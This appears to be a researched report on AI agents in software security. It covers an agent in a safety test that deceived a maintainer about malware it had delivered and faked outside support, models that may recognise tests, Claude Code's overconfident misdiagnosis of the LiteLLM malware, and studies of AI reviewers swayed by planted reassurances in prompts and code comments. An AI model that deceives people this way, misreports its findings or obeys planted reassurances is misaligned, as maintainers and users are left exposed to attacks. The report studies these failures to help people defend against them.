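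Järviniemi and colleagues offer a better comparison. They gave eight models the same 100 simulated scenarios, each a hacking challenge with a named target and a history of failed attempts, and recorded how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. Mythos 5 did so in 60 per cent of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7 per cent. GPT-6 Astra, a newer OpenAI model, came second at 32 per cent, but its output usually included a statement that the tool results were fabricated, so its behaviour against real targets might differ. Anthropic's later models scored between 0 and 1 per cent. Anthropic may have fixed the problem, or the newer models may be better at detecting tests. Mythos 5's output mentioned the possibility of a test in only 2 per cent of runs, while its successors' output did so much more often.

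Neither these percentages nor the 10 in 122 from the original test are rates for ordinary use. The 10 in 122 figure pools seven models, five of which took no unsanctioned actions in their 44 runs. Asking a coding agent to fix a date format is also very different from running an unfiltered hacking test. Estimating how often an agent would lie about malware during ordinary coding work would require examining a large sample of such sessions. AISI said in August that there was no clear indication of similar activity outside testing.

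### Who has checked the account

AISI ran the test that went wrong and Anthropic made the model, so each has a stake in how people understand the incident. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, reports that some commentators wondered whether this and similar incidents were a stunt to show off how powerful the models were. The archived GitHub messages and Demir's account make it hard to believe that the attack was a stunt, but they cannot confirm what either organisation says about the agent's reasoning.

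In its first statement, quoted in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) on the day of the disclosure, Anthropic called for "a broader conversation" about how to evaluate capable agents safely. The company was working on its October analysis by the end of August, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). AISI and Anthropic shared and discussed findings while they worked, so they did not reach the same conclusions entirely independently.

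METR's review would come closer to that. AISI said in August that it was still settling the scope with METR, and in October that it was sharing the transcripts and giving METR the relevant access. METR also has a separate agreement with Anthropic for an investigation of incidents in Anthropic's own cybersecurity evaluations, not the attack on myNetwork. That agreement initially runs for eight weeks and lets Anthropic employees share confidential information.

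### Fake accounts before the agent

People were using invented accounts to manipulate open-source maintainers well before 2026. The best-known case is XZ Utils, a set of compression tools found on most Linux systems. In 2022, accounts under names such as Jigar Kumar and Dennis Ens complained on the project's mailing list about slow progress and pressed its maintainer, Lasse Collin, to share control. Collin was unpaid and had mentioned mental health problems. A contributor called Jia Tan, who had been submitting useful patches, gradually took over much of the work and in early 2024 released versions containing a backdoor, a hidden way into affected machines. Many investigators think the accounts that pressed Collin were part of the same operation as Jia Tan, though nobody has publicly established who was behind it.

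Those accounts wanted control of the project, and they had no warning to suppress because nobody had yet noticed anything wrong. A closer parallel to the myNetwork denials came in March 2024, when Valgrind, a tool that detects memory errors, began to report problems in the backdoored release. Jia Tan issued a supposed fix that blamed the compiler and described the reports as false. This was a specific but untrue technical explanation for a real symptom of the attack. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, exposed the backdoor a few weeks later after investigating why logins on his machine had become slightly slower.

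The attackers in the LiteLLM case of March 2026 made no such effort. When users discussed the compromised package on the project's GitHub page, generic comments flooded the thread, and someone used a maintainer's hijacked account to close it. The comments buried the evidence without answering it, and the closure made it look as if a maintainer had decided there was nothing left to discuss. There is no known evidence that an AI agent wrote the comments, and a short script with a list of stock phrases could have posted them.

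Anthropic (2026) describes an earlier incident in which a maintainer of matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts, rejected a pull request from an autonomous AI agent known as MJ Rathbun. The agent then published a personal attack on him to pressure him into changing his mind. It was not trying to discredit a security warning, though.

The myNetwork agent combined behaviours that had appeared separately in these cases. Like Jia Tan, it answered a technical objection in technical terms and kept adapting. It denied the specific behaviour Demir had described, replaced the code he had objected to, and later blamed an accident. Like the accounts around XZ Utils, it faked support from an apparent outsider. But no person chose these replies or told it to deceive anyone. AISI described the deception as a by-product of pursuing the task and said it had never before seen risks from autonomy and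 deception appear so clearly in the real world without specific prompting.

The agent did no better than earlier human attackers. Jia Tan spent more than two years earning trust and got a backdoor into released software, while the agent's accounts had little history and its pull request failed within two days. But an agent can now do the work of arguing with every doubter. That used to take a person who understood the code and had hours to spare, which is one reason the LiteLLM thread got stock phrases instead of rebuttals. A maintainer who sees a detailed, patient answer to a malware warning can no longer assume that a person cared enough to write it.

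## How did a helpful agent mistake a real attack for a harmless fault?

On the morning of 24 March 2026, a laptop belonging to Callum McMahon, a machine-learning engineer at FutureSearch, slowed almost to a halt. The program that lists running processes took tens of seconds to load, then showed about 11,000 of them, including many Python commands that contained a long string of unreadable text. McMahon photographed the screen, forced the laptop off, restarted it and asked Claude Code what had happened. Claude Code had no reason to hide an attack, unlike the agent that argued with Demir, but it still suggested three harmless causes before it found the malware.

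### How the malware ran

McMahon's code editor, Cursor, starts small helper programs called MCP servers, which connect AI tools to other services. One of them was an old FutureSearch server that depended on LiteLLM. When Cursor tried to load it that morning at 10:58 UTC, a tool called uvx automatically fetched the newest LiteLLM release, version 1.82.8.

LiteLLM's founders think the attackers stole the project's publishing credentials through a compromised copy of Trivy, a security scanner that ran in its automated build system (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026, *Security Townhall Updates*). The founders found no malicious code in the project's main branch.

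The poisoned release contained a file named litellm_init.pth. Python looks for files ending in .pth every time it starts. These files normally list extra folders where Python should look for code, but Python also executes any line in them that begins with "import". HiddenLayer's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026) explains that starting Python where the package was installed was enough to trigger the malware, even if the program didn't use LiteLLM.

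The line in this file started a second copy of Python and passed it the rest of the malware, encoded as plain text in base64. Python reads the file whenever it starts, so the second copy started a third. The malware then launched another copy to run its credential-stealing code, and that copy read the file too. Programmers call this a fork bomb. If each copy starts two more, thirteen or fourteen rounds are enough to reach 11,000 processes. McMahon's laptop could run that many because he had raised its process limit to 16,000 for his own work.

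The attackers had not intended this. McMahon, posting on Hacker News as Fibonar, blamed a missing option, "-S", which makes Python skip the startup step that reads .pth files. According to InfoQ, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy noted that without this mistake the malware would have gone unnoticed for much longer.

FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) reports that the malware behind the fork bomb collected server login keys, cloud and database passwords, command histories and cryptocurrency wallets, encrypted them and sent them to a web address that LiteLLM did not own. It also tried to install a background service that would survive a restart. This service was disguised as a "System Telemetry Service", according to the official advisory, which Schaumann (2026) posted to a security mailing list in *backdoor in litellm version 1.82.7*.

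### Three innocent explanations

The agent ran 37 shell commands before its first answer, according to the transcript that FutureSearch published, but it analysed the wrong shutdown. McMahon had forced the laptop off at 11:09, which left no diagnostic report, and the agent instead used a report from 01:36 that morning. It concluded that a Claude Code session or a Python script had probably got stuck in a loop. It said that Python tools, including its own, used encoded commands to avoid problems with quotation marks, so the pattern "is not malware". It added "No persistence mechanisms found", meaning that it had found nothing set up to restart malicious code, and described the laptop as "clean after reboot".

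McMahon then typed in the start of the unreadable string from his photograph. It decoded to two lines, "import subprocess" and "import tempfile", which load standard Python modules for starting other programs and making temporary files. The agent took this as a sign of Claude Code's own activity and said a stuck session was "almost certainly" responsible. In his later account for FutureSearch, McMahon recalled that the agent became "adamant that this was its own doing". He had seen many bugs in Claude Code but did not believe this explanation.

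McMahon told the agent to look through Claude Code's logs. After 54 more commands, the agent reported that no session log covered 09:43 to 11:08, and relied on the 01:36 report instead. McMahon replied that he had not been at his laptop at 01:36 and that the overnight shutdown was probably unrelated.

The agent only then focused on the right incident, and it shifted the blame to Cursor, which had begun installing an update at 10:59. It said Cursor had shut down badly, left old processes running and started new ones in a cascade. It now attributed the encoded commands to Cursor's search for Python installations, although it had not found their text in Cursor's files or in Claude Code's.

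This explanation was also wrong, although the agent's timeline included the actual cause. The old FutureSearch server had downloaded LiteLLM at 10:58, just before the processes began to multiply, and the agent listed this download but overlooked its importance. The agent also mentioned a request for network access, which it treated as having made the jam worse. McMahon remembered Cursor asking for that access as the machine froze. Malware trying to send out stolen data could produce such a request, but nobody has established what caused this one.

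The agent twice recommended limiting the laptop to 2,048 processes to prevent another fork bomb. This could have made matters worse, because the fork bomb was the only symptom McMahon had noticed. With the limit in place, the malware might have kept running while the laptop seemed to work normally.

### The search that found the file

The next message in the transcript is an automatic notice that a background search of installed tools for the base64 text had finished. The agent must have started this search before it blamed Cursor, so it offered its "best reconstruction" without waiting for the most useful test. McMahon never had to reject the Cursor theory, but his earlier refusals had kept the investigation going long enough for the search to happen.

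It found the text in litellm_init.pth, in the download cache of uv, the package manager that includes uvx. At 11:40, 27 minutes after the investigation began, the agent told him, "This is malware in the litellm PyPI package."

The search succeeded because each explanation implied that the text would be in a different place. If Claude Code or Cursor had produced the commands, the exact text would probably have appeared in that program's files or logs. If it came from a malicious package, it would be in the package. The longer string could distinguish between these explanations, but the two lines decoded from it could not, since harmless scripts and malware both often use those modules.

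McMahon asked for confirmation, and the agent showed him that the file's opening line matched the text in his photograph. It also found traces of the malware's attempt to keep itself running after a restart, which it had missed earlier. At 11:07 the malware had created a file called sysmon.py in a hidden settings folder, but it was empty because the forced restart had interrupted the installation. The agent's first check had covered scheduled tasks and the places where Mac programs register to start automatically, but the malware was built around a Linux service and had left its file elsewhere.

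The agent was nearly right about persistence, since an empty file could not restart anything, but it was wrong that the laptop was clean. Two copies of the malicious .pth file were still in uv's cache. The agent deleted both, but McMahon later triggered the malware again by reopening Cursor, which was still set to load the old server with its unpinned dependency.

### Checking that LiteLLM was to blame

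McMahon still found it hard to believe that he was among the first victims. He wrote on Hacker News that he asked the agent for existing reports because he assumed somebody else must already have found the attack if it was real. There were no reports, and the agent, which had the malicious file by then, correctly concluded from this that the attack was new.

It then checked the package's manifest, which lists each file in the package with a checksum, a short code calculated from the file's contents that changes if the file is changed. The manifest included litellm_init.pth, which suggested that the file had arrived with LiteLLM rather than being added to the laptop later. But someone with control of the laptop could have altered the manifest too.

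The missing GitHub tag was weaker evidence than the manifest, because a maintainer can simply forget to add one.

McMahon told the agent to download the package from PyPI again, inside a Docker container isolated from the rest of the machine, and to be careful not to run it. The new copy contained a 34,628-byte litellm_init.pth with the same opening line. This copy had never been through the laptop's cache, so PyPI had to be distributing the malware. In *My minute-by-minute response to the LiteLLM malware attack*, Willison (2026) highlighted this step when he recommended the transcript.

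McMahon's later account says the agent reproduced the "entire malware trigger" in the container two minutes after finding the file. The transcript instead shows a download followed by a look at the contents, which is safer, and its timeline puts the confirmation at 11:58, 18 minutes after the discovery. One commenter in the Hacker News thread thought even this shouldn't be left to an agent, since a person could do it in one or two commands and an agent might run the malware by accident.

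The agent that ran all these checks had already been wrong three times, but each check produced a file, a list or a timestamp that McMahon could inspect himself. People outside FutureSearch also examined the package. The official advisory credits McMahon as the reporter and also names a coordinator and an analyst.

### Where the reasoning went wrong

The agent had good reason to start with a harmless explanation. As McMahon pointed out in its defence, most frozen laptops are not under attack, and very few people are among the first victims of an undocumented attack. Suppose that malware causes one such freeze in 1,000, and that encoded commands which keep multiplying are 20 times as likely when malware is present as when it is not. The chance of malware would then be about 2 per cent. That would justify saying "this is probably a bug", but not "this is not malware". With every password on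 the machine at risk, a 2 per cent chance is high enough to warrant a search that takes a few minutes.

The agent also associated encoded Python commands with its own tool, so it took them as a sign that nothing was wrong. It could have tested this by running a command through the tool and comparing how it appeared in the process list. It also offered reassurance that every process it had examined traced back to Claude Code, uv or the terminal, but uv had downloaded the malware. Supply-chain attacks arrive through trusted tools, so a trusted parent process is weak evidence that its child process is harmless.

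The agent also handled missing evidence badly. A Claude Code session that launched thousands of commands would probably have left a log, so the gap in the logs between 09:43 and 11:08 was evidence against the agent's theory. The agent asked McMahon whether he had been running another copy that "might not have written logs" instead of lowering its confidence. It also had reason for doubt in the 01:36 report, which listed 162 processes when McMahon had described 11,000.

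Meanwhile the agent's claims became stronger. It first called the loop the "likely" cause, then "almost certainly" the cause, and finally stated as fact that the decoded lines were the start of a Claude Code wrapper. It also changed its account of the earlier evidence. In its first answer, it said the 01:36 report contained 14 orphaned Python processes, meaning processes whose parent program had exited. Two answers later, it said there were 21, all running base64 commands. The report seems to have shown only the name of an internal Python function that runs any command given as text. The agent appears to have taken the base64 detail from McMahon's description of the later incident.

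The agent had run 130 shell commands by the time it blamed Cursor. Its answers included process numbers and timestamps, which made them look well supported. Most of these details were probably accurate, but they could not show where the encoded text had come from.

An assistant can also deny an attack because its training data ended before the attack happened. Columbia Journalism Review describes a test that the magazine *WIRED* ran hours after US forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026. ChatGPT answered, "That didn't happen." Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro* reports that the search tool Perplexity also denied the raid, and that the testers used the free, default versions of the chatbots. A web search should correct this kind of error when news coverage exists, but it would not have helped McMahon at 11:13, when the poisoned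 release was 21 minutes old and nobody had published a warning.

### What the agent got right, and what the delay cost

McMahon said he would never have found the package in uv's cache on his own. Once the agent had the file, it worked out what the malware stole and where the data went, before any security researcher had published an analysis. It suggested contacting PyPI's security team and gave the address. McMahon wrote the emails, and the agent drafted the public warning and published it in about three minutes. Another developer found the malware at around the same time. He wrote in the Hacker News thread that he had no idea how to contact PyPI, so he emailed LiteLLM's maintainers and posted publicly.

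The first email went out at 11:58, 45 minutes after McMahon asked for help, and by 12:04 he was sharing the warning on Reddit. That was 72 minutes after the attackers uploaded version 1.82.8 at 10:52, though the transcript's timeline wrongly describes it as 72 minutes "from first symptom".

After the discovery, the agent listed eight "immediate actions" that included replacing passwords and keys but not disconnecting the laptop. Malware that is still active can steal the replacements, and the official advisory tells victims to isolate affected systems. A security worker on Hacker News criticized the same omission after reading that McMahon had reopened Cursor. The agent had also deleted the cached copies of the malware, whereas LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) advises victims to preserve such files if a security team is investigating.

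The harm the wrong answers could do depends on how long the malware was available, and the sources disagree about that. LiteLLM says it was available for about 40 minutes, starting when an earlier poisoned version, 1.82.7, was uploaded at 10:39. FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* says 46 minutes, with PyPI blocking both versions at 11:25. But McMahon's agent downloaded a fresh copy well after that. PyPI's *Incident Report: LiteLLM/Telnyx supply-chain attacks* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes, which fits his transcript much better. According to that report, PyPI was first alerted 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload, at 11:58, the same minute as McMahon's email, and quarantined the package about 72 minutes later. In between, according to the Linux news site LWN, spam on GitHub led someone to advise people to follow the discussion on Hacker News instead.

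PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads over the whole period, or roughly 780 a minute. At that rate, users and automated systems downloaded the malware about 21,000 times during the 27 minutes that the agent took to find it. A better investigation would still have taken some of that time, and an earlier email might not have brought the quarantine forward by the same amount.

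## How often do agents dismiss real vulnerabilities?

Researchers have measured how often agents make mistakes like Claude Code's misdiagnosis of the LiteLLM malware by giving agents security findings already known to be real or false and counting the real ones they rejected. The share of real findings rejected ranged from none to two thirds, and was higher for some kinds of flaw. None of the agents in these experiments had a reason to deceive anyone.

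### How an agent reaches a verdict

Most of the experiments use warnings from static analysis tools, which examine source code without running it and flag possible flaws. These tools can produce thousands of warnings, many of them false, so many teams would like an agent to sort them.

*Sifting the Noise* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) gives an example of a false warning. A web program stores a visitor's text in a table under one key and a fixed, harmless value under another. It then reads back the harmless value and uses it in a system command. Two popular tools, CodeQL and Semgrep, warned that a visitor could run commands on the server. They had tracked that the visitor's text went into the table and that a value came out, but not which value it was.

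An agent that receives this warning opens the file and follows the value from where it enters the program to where the program uses it. If the value passes through other files, the agent opens those too. It may do a calculation or write a small test. Then it labels the warning a "real vulnerability" or a "false alarm".

Agents mostly read code rather than run it. Xiong and Zhang examined 256 cases in which an agent correctly rejected a false warning that the same model, without tools, had accepted. In about half, the agent had looked at a file other than the flagged one. It ran short Python commands in 39 cases, for instance to calculate a sum that determined which branch of the program would run. It tried to compile or run Java code to test the suspicious logic directly in only four cases, and the test machine had no Java compiler.

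Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III*, point out that dismissing a warning takes much more evidence than confirming a bug. An agent can confirm a bug by finding one way of running the program that triggers it, but to dismiss a warning it has to show that no way of running the program triggers the bug. Agents usually support a dismissal with a paragraph of plausible reasoning, which can't show that.

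### What a filter removes and what it loses

An agent used to filter vulnerability reports can be measured by the share of false reports it rejects and the share of real reports it rejects. An agent that rejects everything scores 100 per cent on both, so a high rejection rate for false reports doesn't show that the filter works unless the rate for real reports is also given.

Neither number is quite what a maintainer wants to know when looking at a pile of rejected reports, which is how many of them are real. That also depends on the mix of reports coming in. Take an invented filter that rejects 90 per cent of false reports and 15 per cent of real ones, and give it 100 reports:

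| Real reports in 100 | False reports rejected | Real reports rejected | Share of rejections that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 72 of 80 | 3 of 20 | 3 of 75 (4%) |
| 60 | 36 of 40 | 9 of 60 | 9 of 45 (20%) |

The filter is equally good in both rows, but a rejection in the second row is five times as likely to be a mistake. So if the reports a project receives get better, its filter's rejections are less reliable. A team that checked a sample of rejections a year ago and found almost no errors would need to check again if its reports have improved since then.

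The loss also depends on what the filter treats as one report. Scanners often group similar detections, and a single verdict on the group throws out any real detections along with the false ones. Sun, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Case-Level Verification in Scanner–LLM Cascades*, tested this with a web scanner on two deliberately vulnerable applications. With one verdict per group, the best filter removed 43 per cent of the scanner's false alarms, and 52 per cent of the vulnerabilities in the test set survived to the final report. When the system resent each suspicious request and judged each response separately, with a prompt tailored to those applications, the figures were 48 and 62 per cent. (Some of the missing vulnerabilities are ones that the scanner never found, so the filter did not lose all of them.)

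### Why one agent rejected most weak-hashing alerts

Xiong and Zhang ran the most detailed study of coding agents in this role. They tested three models from 2025 or earlier (Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5 and DeepSeek Chat) in three agent frameworks (Aider, OpenHands and SWE-agent), which give a model tools and let it work in steps. Their main test set was the OWASP Benchmark, which contains 2,740 small Java web programs. Of these, 1,415 have a planted flaw and 1,325 look similar but are safe.

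Together, four static analysis tools flagged 98 per cent of the safe programs. SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4 did best at clearing them, leaving 6.3 per cent still flagged, compared with 23 per cent when Claude Sonnet 4 answered in one go without tools. These figures cover only safe programs, so they don't measure how often the agent dismissed real vulnerabilities.

But Xiong and Zhang then gave the same agent the programs with real flaws. It finished 1,411 of them and called 314 false alarms, or 22 per cent. The losses were very uneven:

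| Planted flaw | Real flaws the agent rejected |
|---|---|
| Cross-site scripting | 0.4% |
| SQL injection | 1.1% |
| Command injection | 2.4% |
| Insecure cookie setting | 50.0% |
| Trust boundary violation | 77.1% |
| Weak cryptography | 77.2% |
| Weak hashing | 84.5% |

The last four rows cover about a quarter of the flawed programs and roughly 290 of the 314 losses, estimated from the percentages. The weak-hashing figure corresponds to 109 of 129 programs.

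The first three flaws in the table each have a path that an agent can trace from an attacker's input to a dangerous operation. A weak hash has no such path, because the flaw is the choice of function. A hash function turns data into a short fingerprint, and some older functions are weak because attackers have learned to produce two inputs with the same fingerprint. An agent that looks for a way to attack the program finds a toy program with nothing worth stealing and concludes that the alert is false. But the alert was correct, because it was only about the function being weak.

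Xiong and Zhang put this more tentatively, suggesting that the agent may treat such alerts as advice about good practice, or assume protections that don't exist. Less evidence supports this explanation than supports the count, because they closely examined how the agent handled false alerts, which it either rejected or wrongly kept, but not the real flaws it wrongly dismissed.

Some of these dismissals may not have been errors. The prompt asked whether each finding was "a real vulnerability or an FP" (a false positive), so an agent could answer that a weak hash in a harmless place is not a vulnerability. Many maintainers would agree if the hash only named temporary files. The 84.5 per cent therefore partly measures disagreement about what counts as a vulnerability. An agent might wrongly reason the same way about a program where the hash protects passwords. The benchmark can't show whether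 it would, because its programs are artificial and nothing depends on their hashes.

Results on real projects were more mixed. Xiong and Zhang randomly selected 50 CodeQL alerts from older versions of Java projects with known vulnerabilities. Two matched known fixes, and one of the researchers judged the other 48 by hand. The counts below, calculated from the published percentages, are for the OpenHands framework with each model. GPT-5 completed only 48 of the 50 alerts.

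| Model | False alerts rejected | Real alerts rejected | Share of rejections that were real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 21 of 31 | 2 of 19 | 9% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 12 of 31 | 0 of 19 | 0% |
| GPT-5 | 28 of 30 | 12 of 18 | 30% |

GPT-5 achieved the study's headline 93 per cent removal rate on real projects by rejecting nearly every alert, including two thirds of the real ones. DeepSeek Chat rejected no real alerts but left most of the false ones in place. These numbers are rough because there are fewer than 20 real alerts per row, but the difference between 0 and 12 real alerts rejected is hard to attribute to chance.

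The best result came from a third set of 50 alerts, in C and C++ projects whose fixes were published after Claude Sonnet 4's training data ended, so the model could not have memorised them. SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4 rejected 21 of 22 false alerts and only one of 28 real ones. Without tools, the model also rejected one real alert, but only eight of the false ones. Giving it all the files that the agent had opened, in a single prompt, changed neither number. The benefit seems to come from looking for evidence step by step rather than from having more code to read. Without its calculation tools, the agent rejected three real alerts instead of one.

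### Results with a 2026 model

Claude Sonnet 4 was more than a year old when most of the work in this section appeared, but the newer GPT-5.5 also missed real bugs. Li and colleagues tested it and three other models on 200 warnings about Android kernel drivers, 40 of which were confirmed bugs. When GPT-5.5 made the final decision, the filters missed 11 to 18 of the 40 bugs (27.5 to 45 per cent), depending on the method. Every model they tried in that role missed some.

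An earlier AI filter and a human reviewer had both missed one of the real bugs in the study. A driver copies values from a user into a list with room for 16 items. Just before the copying, the code checks that the user's number is no greater than 16, so the warning about writing past the end of the list looks false. But the number is a 64-bit value that can be negative, and a negative number passes the check. The program then keeps only its lowest 32 bits, which can turn a huge negative number into a small positive one. For example, −(2³² − 17) becomes 17, and the program writes past the end of the list. The check is a few lines away from the copying, but the definition that makes it insufficient is in another part of the kernel.

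Li and colleagues' own system, Evident, uses a conventional analysis tool called Frama-C/Eva, rather than the model's judgment, to decide whether to dismiss a warning. The model writes a small test program that recreates the conditions around the suspicious code, and Frama-C/Eva works out whether the error could occur there for any permitted input. Evident dismisses the warning only if the tool rules out the error. The test program can hide a bug if the model builds in a false assumption, such as that the input is between 0 and 16. To prevent this, Evident makes the relevant numbers cover their full range. It also checks whether the test program exercises the reported path.

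Across the four models, Evident removed 49 to 64 per cent of the false alarms and missed none of the 40 bugs, a large improvement on missing 11 to 18. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the checks are not a proof. Zero misses in 40 is also compatible with a true miss rate of several per cent.

With GPT-5.5, the filters that missed those bugs had higher overall accuracy than Evident, by 2 to 5.5 percentage points. Four fifths of the warnings were false, so a filter gains more accuracy by rejecting freely than it loses by missing bugs. Rejecting all 200 warnings would have given 80 per cent accuracy, higher than any of these GPT-5.5 filters achieved.

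*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) reports a similar loss outside code review, in a test where a language model sorted alerts about possible network intrusions. The model closed about 90 per cent of the false alerts, but also 21 to 31 of the 59 alerts that showed it evidence of a real attack. Some attacks had set off several alerts, so closing one did not always hide the attack from analysts, but 12 to 17 of the 39 detected attacks disappeared from their queue entirely.

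Models can also err towards accepting invalid reports. *From Reviewers' Lens* (2025) looked at reports submitted to bug bounty programmes, in which companies pay outsiders for finding flaws. The models did well on valid reports but often failed to recognise invalid ones. A likely reason is that the person submitting a bug bounty report argues that the flaw is real, whereas a static analysis warning is a line or two of output with no argument.

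### Elastic's triage agent

Elastic, the company behind the Elasticsearch search engine, uses an AI agent to process the bug bounty reports it receives. The system, described in Elastic's *Agents vs. agents*, runs on Anthropic's Claude and costs about $2 for a typical report, whereas a senior engineer would spend 30 to 60 minutes on one.

The analysis has eight stages. The agent summarises the claim, judges whether the behaviour is a security problem, and asks who could realistically exploit it and whether that person would gain anything they don't already have. It then checks that Elastic supports the affected product and version, scores the severity, decides whether a machine could reproduce the problem, makes a recommendation and re-examines its own reasoning. Elastic wrote many product-specific rules for this analysis. For instance, some Elastic features make web requests on a user's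 behalf by design, so these requests count as a vulnerability only if they get around a restriction.

A separate reviewer, also Claude, then assesses the report before seeing the first analysis. If the two assessments differ fundamentally, the system stops and passes both to an engineer. In Elastic's tests, the reviewer caught problems in roughly 15 per cent of cases.

If the analysis recommends it, another temporary machine tries to reproduce the flaw in an isolated copy of Elastic's software. Elastic calls this step expensive but decisive. The agent rejects about 70 per cent of reports during the analysis, so they are never tested this way. The system's strongest check therefore helps Elastic avoid accepting false reports but cannot recover a real one that the agent has misread and rejected.

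An engineer is supposed to catch that, since the agent can only leave an internal comment and an engineer makes the final decision on every report that gets this far. HackerOne, the platform that hosts the programme, filters reports with its own AI first, and Elastic gives no error rate for that stage. Elastic argues that because engineers review the reports, the agent's accuracy affects efficiency and not safety. That holds only if engineers read a report the agent has rejected as carefully as they would have without its verdict at the top. They may not, since Elastic found that both people and AI tend to adopt the framing of whatever they read first. In more than 30 per cent of analyses, early versions of the agent repeated a report's language without checking it.

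Elastic compared the agent's recommendations with past human decisions on 764 reports, and they agreed 85 per cent of the time. It has not published how many real reports the agent wrongly rejected, and that number can't be calculated from the figures it did publish. On a sample of 300 reports, the agent agreed with people 84 per cent of the time, and people had also accepted 68 per cent of the reports it accepted. If the agent accepted half of that sample, it wrongly rejected no real reports. If it accepted 30 per cent, it wrongly rejected about 19 of 80 real reports, or nearly a quarter.

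When Elastic ran the agent on its full history of more than 3,300 reports, it found that some of the losses came from the agent being too ready to dismiss reports of cross-site scripting, a flaw that lets an attacker run code in another user's browser. The 300-report sample had contained too few of these reports to reveal the problem. Elastic then adjusted the rules, and says it will publish results from live use when it has enough of them. Xiong and Zhang's agent lost almost no real vulnerabilities in this category, so a team can't assume that a low loss rate on a benchmark will carry over to its own product.

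### What sways a verdict

An AI reviewer usually receives code together with a description of the change, the author's name and perhaps the result of an earlier scan. All of these can change its verdict, even though none of them affects whether the code contains a vulnerability.

In *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) measured how often models dismiss real vulnerabilities when the code stays the same but a sentence in the prompt changes. They tested eight models, including GPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 435 vulnerable C and C++ functions and the fixed version of each. The share of vulnerabilities that Claude Sonnet 4.6 found was 28 percentage points lower when the prompt said an automated analysis had marked the code safe than when it said the code had been marked vulnerable. Compared with a neutral prompt, the claim of safety lowered that share by about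 12 points.

The open models in the study found on average 18 to 24 points fewer vulnerabilities in code attributed to a respected developer than in the same code attributed to a newcomer. The author's reputation had little overall effect on Claude or GPT. Some cues had the opposite of the expected effect on GPT 5.2, which flagged less code after reading that an earlier analysis had found it vulnerable.

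A project's own instructions can also lead agents to dismiss real vulnerabilities. Reminding the models that recognising safe code keeps development moving lowered detection by 25 points on average. Detection was about the same as with a neutral prompt when the models were reminded that a missed vulnerability could lead to a breach. A maintainer tired of false alarms could easily write the first kind of instruction with good intentions.

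In these tests, whatever made a model flag more of the vulnerable functions, including suspicious wording, also made it flag more of the fixed ones, by almost the same amount. Shahriar and colleagues compare this to a volume knob, because the models became more or less willing to call code vulnerable without getting any better at telling which code was. When a cue pushed a model to flag something, the model often named a flaw that did not exist.

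Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agrees Too Much*, found the same sensitivity in whole files. They told six models that a file was free of a particular kind of flaw when it contained one. Detection by GPT-4o-mini, an older and smaller model, fell from 97 to 4 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 97 to 76 per cent, and Claude Opus 4.5 only from 96 to 89, a drop that could be chance. Newer and larger models seem to resist the false assurance better. But the high starting figures overstate how well all the models recognise flaws, because with neutral wording even Opus 4.5 cleared only 12 per cent of the *fixed* files, and a model that flags almost every file will also flag most of the vulnerable ones. For 46 per cent of the vulnerable files that Opus 4.5 flagged, it gave the wrong reason.

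The same researchers then tested two review tools that real projects use, Claude Code and CodeRabbit, in private copies of 20 projects. Crude reassurances in a change's description did not work and sometimes led the tools to scrutinize the change more closely, but descriptions refined using the tool's own feedback got 32 of 33 known vulnerabilities past review. Removing the description before the review restored detection in every affected case. This defence is easy to apply, but a reviewer without the description can't tell whether the code does what its author intended.

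### Reassurance gets less scrutiny than alarm

Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, found that false "safe" and false "vulnerable" claims do different amounts of damage when they are specific. This means context does more than raise or lower a model's overall tendency to report vulnerabilities. They gave models a function to audit, with notes from an analysis tool about which operations were protected by checks. Some notes were true. Others falsely stated that a missing check existed, and named the line, or falsely stated that an existing check was missing. The models could have verified any of the notes by reading the function.

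A DeepSeek model called deepseek-chat found 75 per cent of the vulnerable functions when given true notes, and 64 per cent when given false assurances about the same operations. False alarms about fixed functions, which were meant to mislead the model, instead raised the share it correctly cleared from 67 to 79 per cent. The model looked for checks that it was told were missing, and found them, but it often accepted assurances that a check was present.

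Liu and Gao repeated the test on seven newer models, including Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2, after writing down their prediction. False assurances again changed verdicts more than false alarms did, and detection fell by 13 to 19 points in four of the seven models. Some of the others were barely affected, mainly because they flagged nearly everything regardless. The models saw only short, isolated functions, so an agent that can explore a whole project might do better or worse.

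This difference between the two studies makes sense because a bare label such as "safe" gives a model nothing to look up, so it can only shift the model's general bias. A model can test in seconds whether a particular check is missing or present, but it has less reason to do so when it has already been told that the check is there. The myNetwork agent's denial to Demir was a specific assurance of this kind.

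Telling the models to be careful with the notes did not reliably help. The most promising instruction worked on the first set of functions but failed on the next. Adding a separate step did help. The model checked each note against the code before the audit and then saw which notes had failed. In a test on 300 new pairs of functions, this raised deepseek-chat's detection under false assurances by 12 points and did not lower it when the notes were true. A second model gained about half as much, which could be chance.

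### Text planted for AI scanners

An attacker can also put the reassurance in the code itself, usually in a comment, which doesn't affect how the program runs. The evidence on whether this works is mixed. Liu and Gao cite two studies. ALIBI found that invented safety claims in comments got vulnerable code past AI detectors, and that hiding the comments from the model was a better defence than telling it to distrust them. Thornton tested 100 samples and found that hostile comments had no significant effect on the leading models. Both results could be right, since the wording and the model clearly matter.

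Someone has tried it in a real attack. Koi, a company that sells software-scanning tools, found a package on npm named eslint-plugin-unicorn-ts-2, which imitated a popular tool for checking JavaScript code. The attacker had included a sentence that the program never used, to assure any AI system reading the file that the code was legitimate. The rest of the package was ordinary malware that, on installation, collected the passwords and keys stored in the computer's environment settings and sent them to the attacker.

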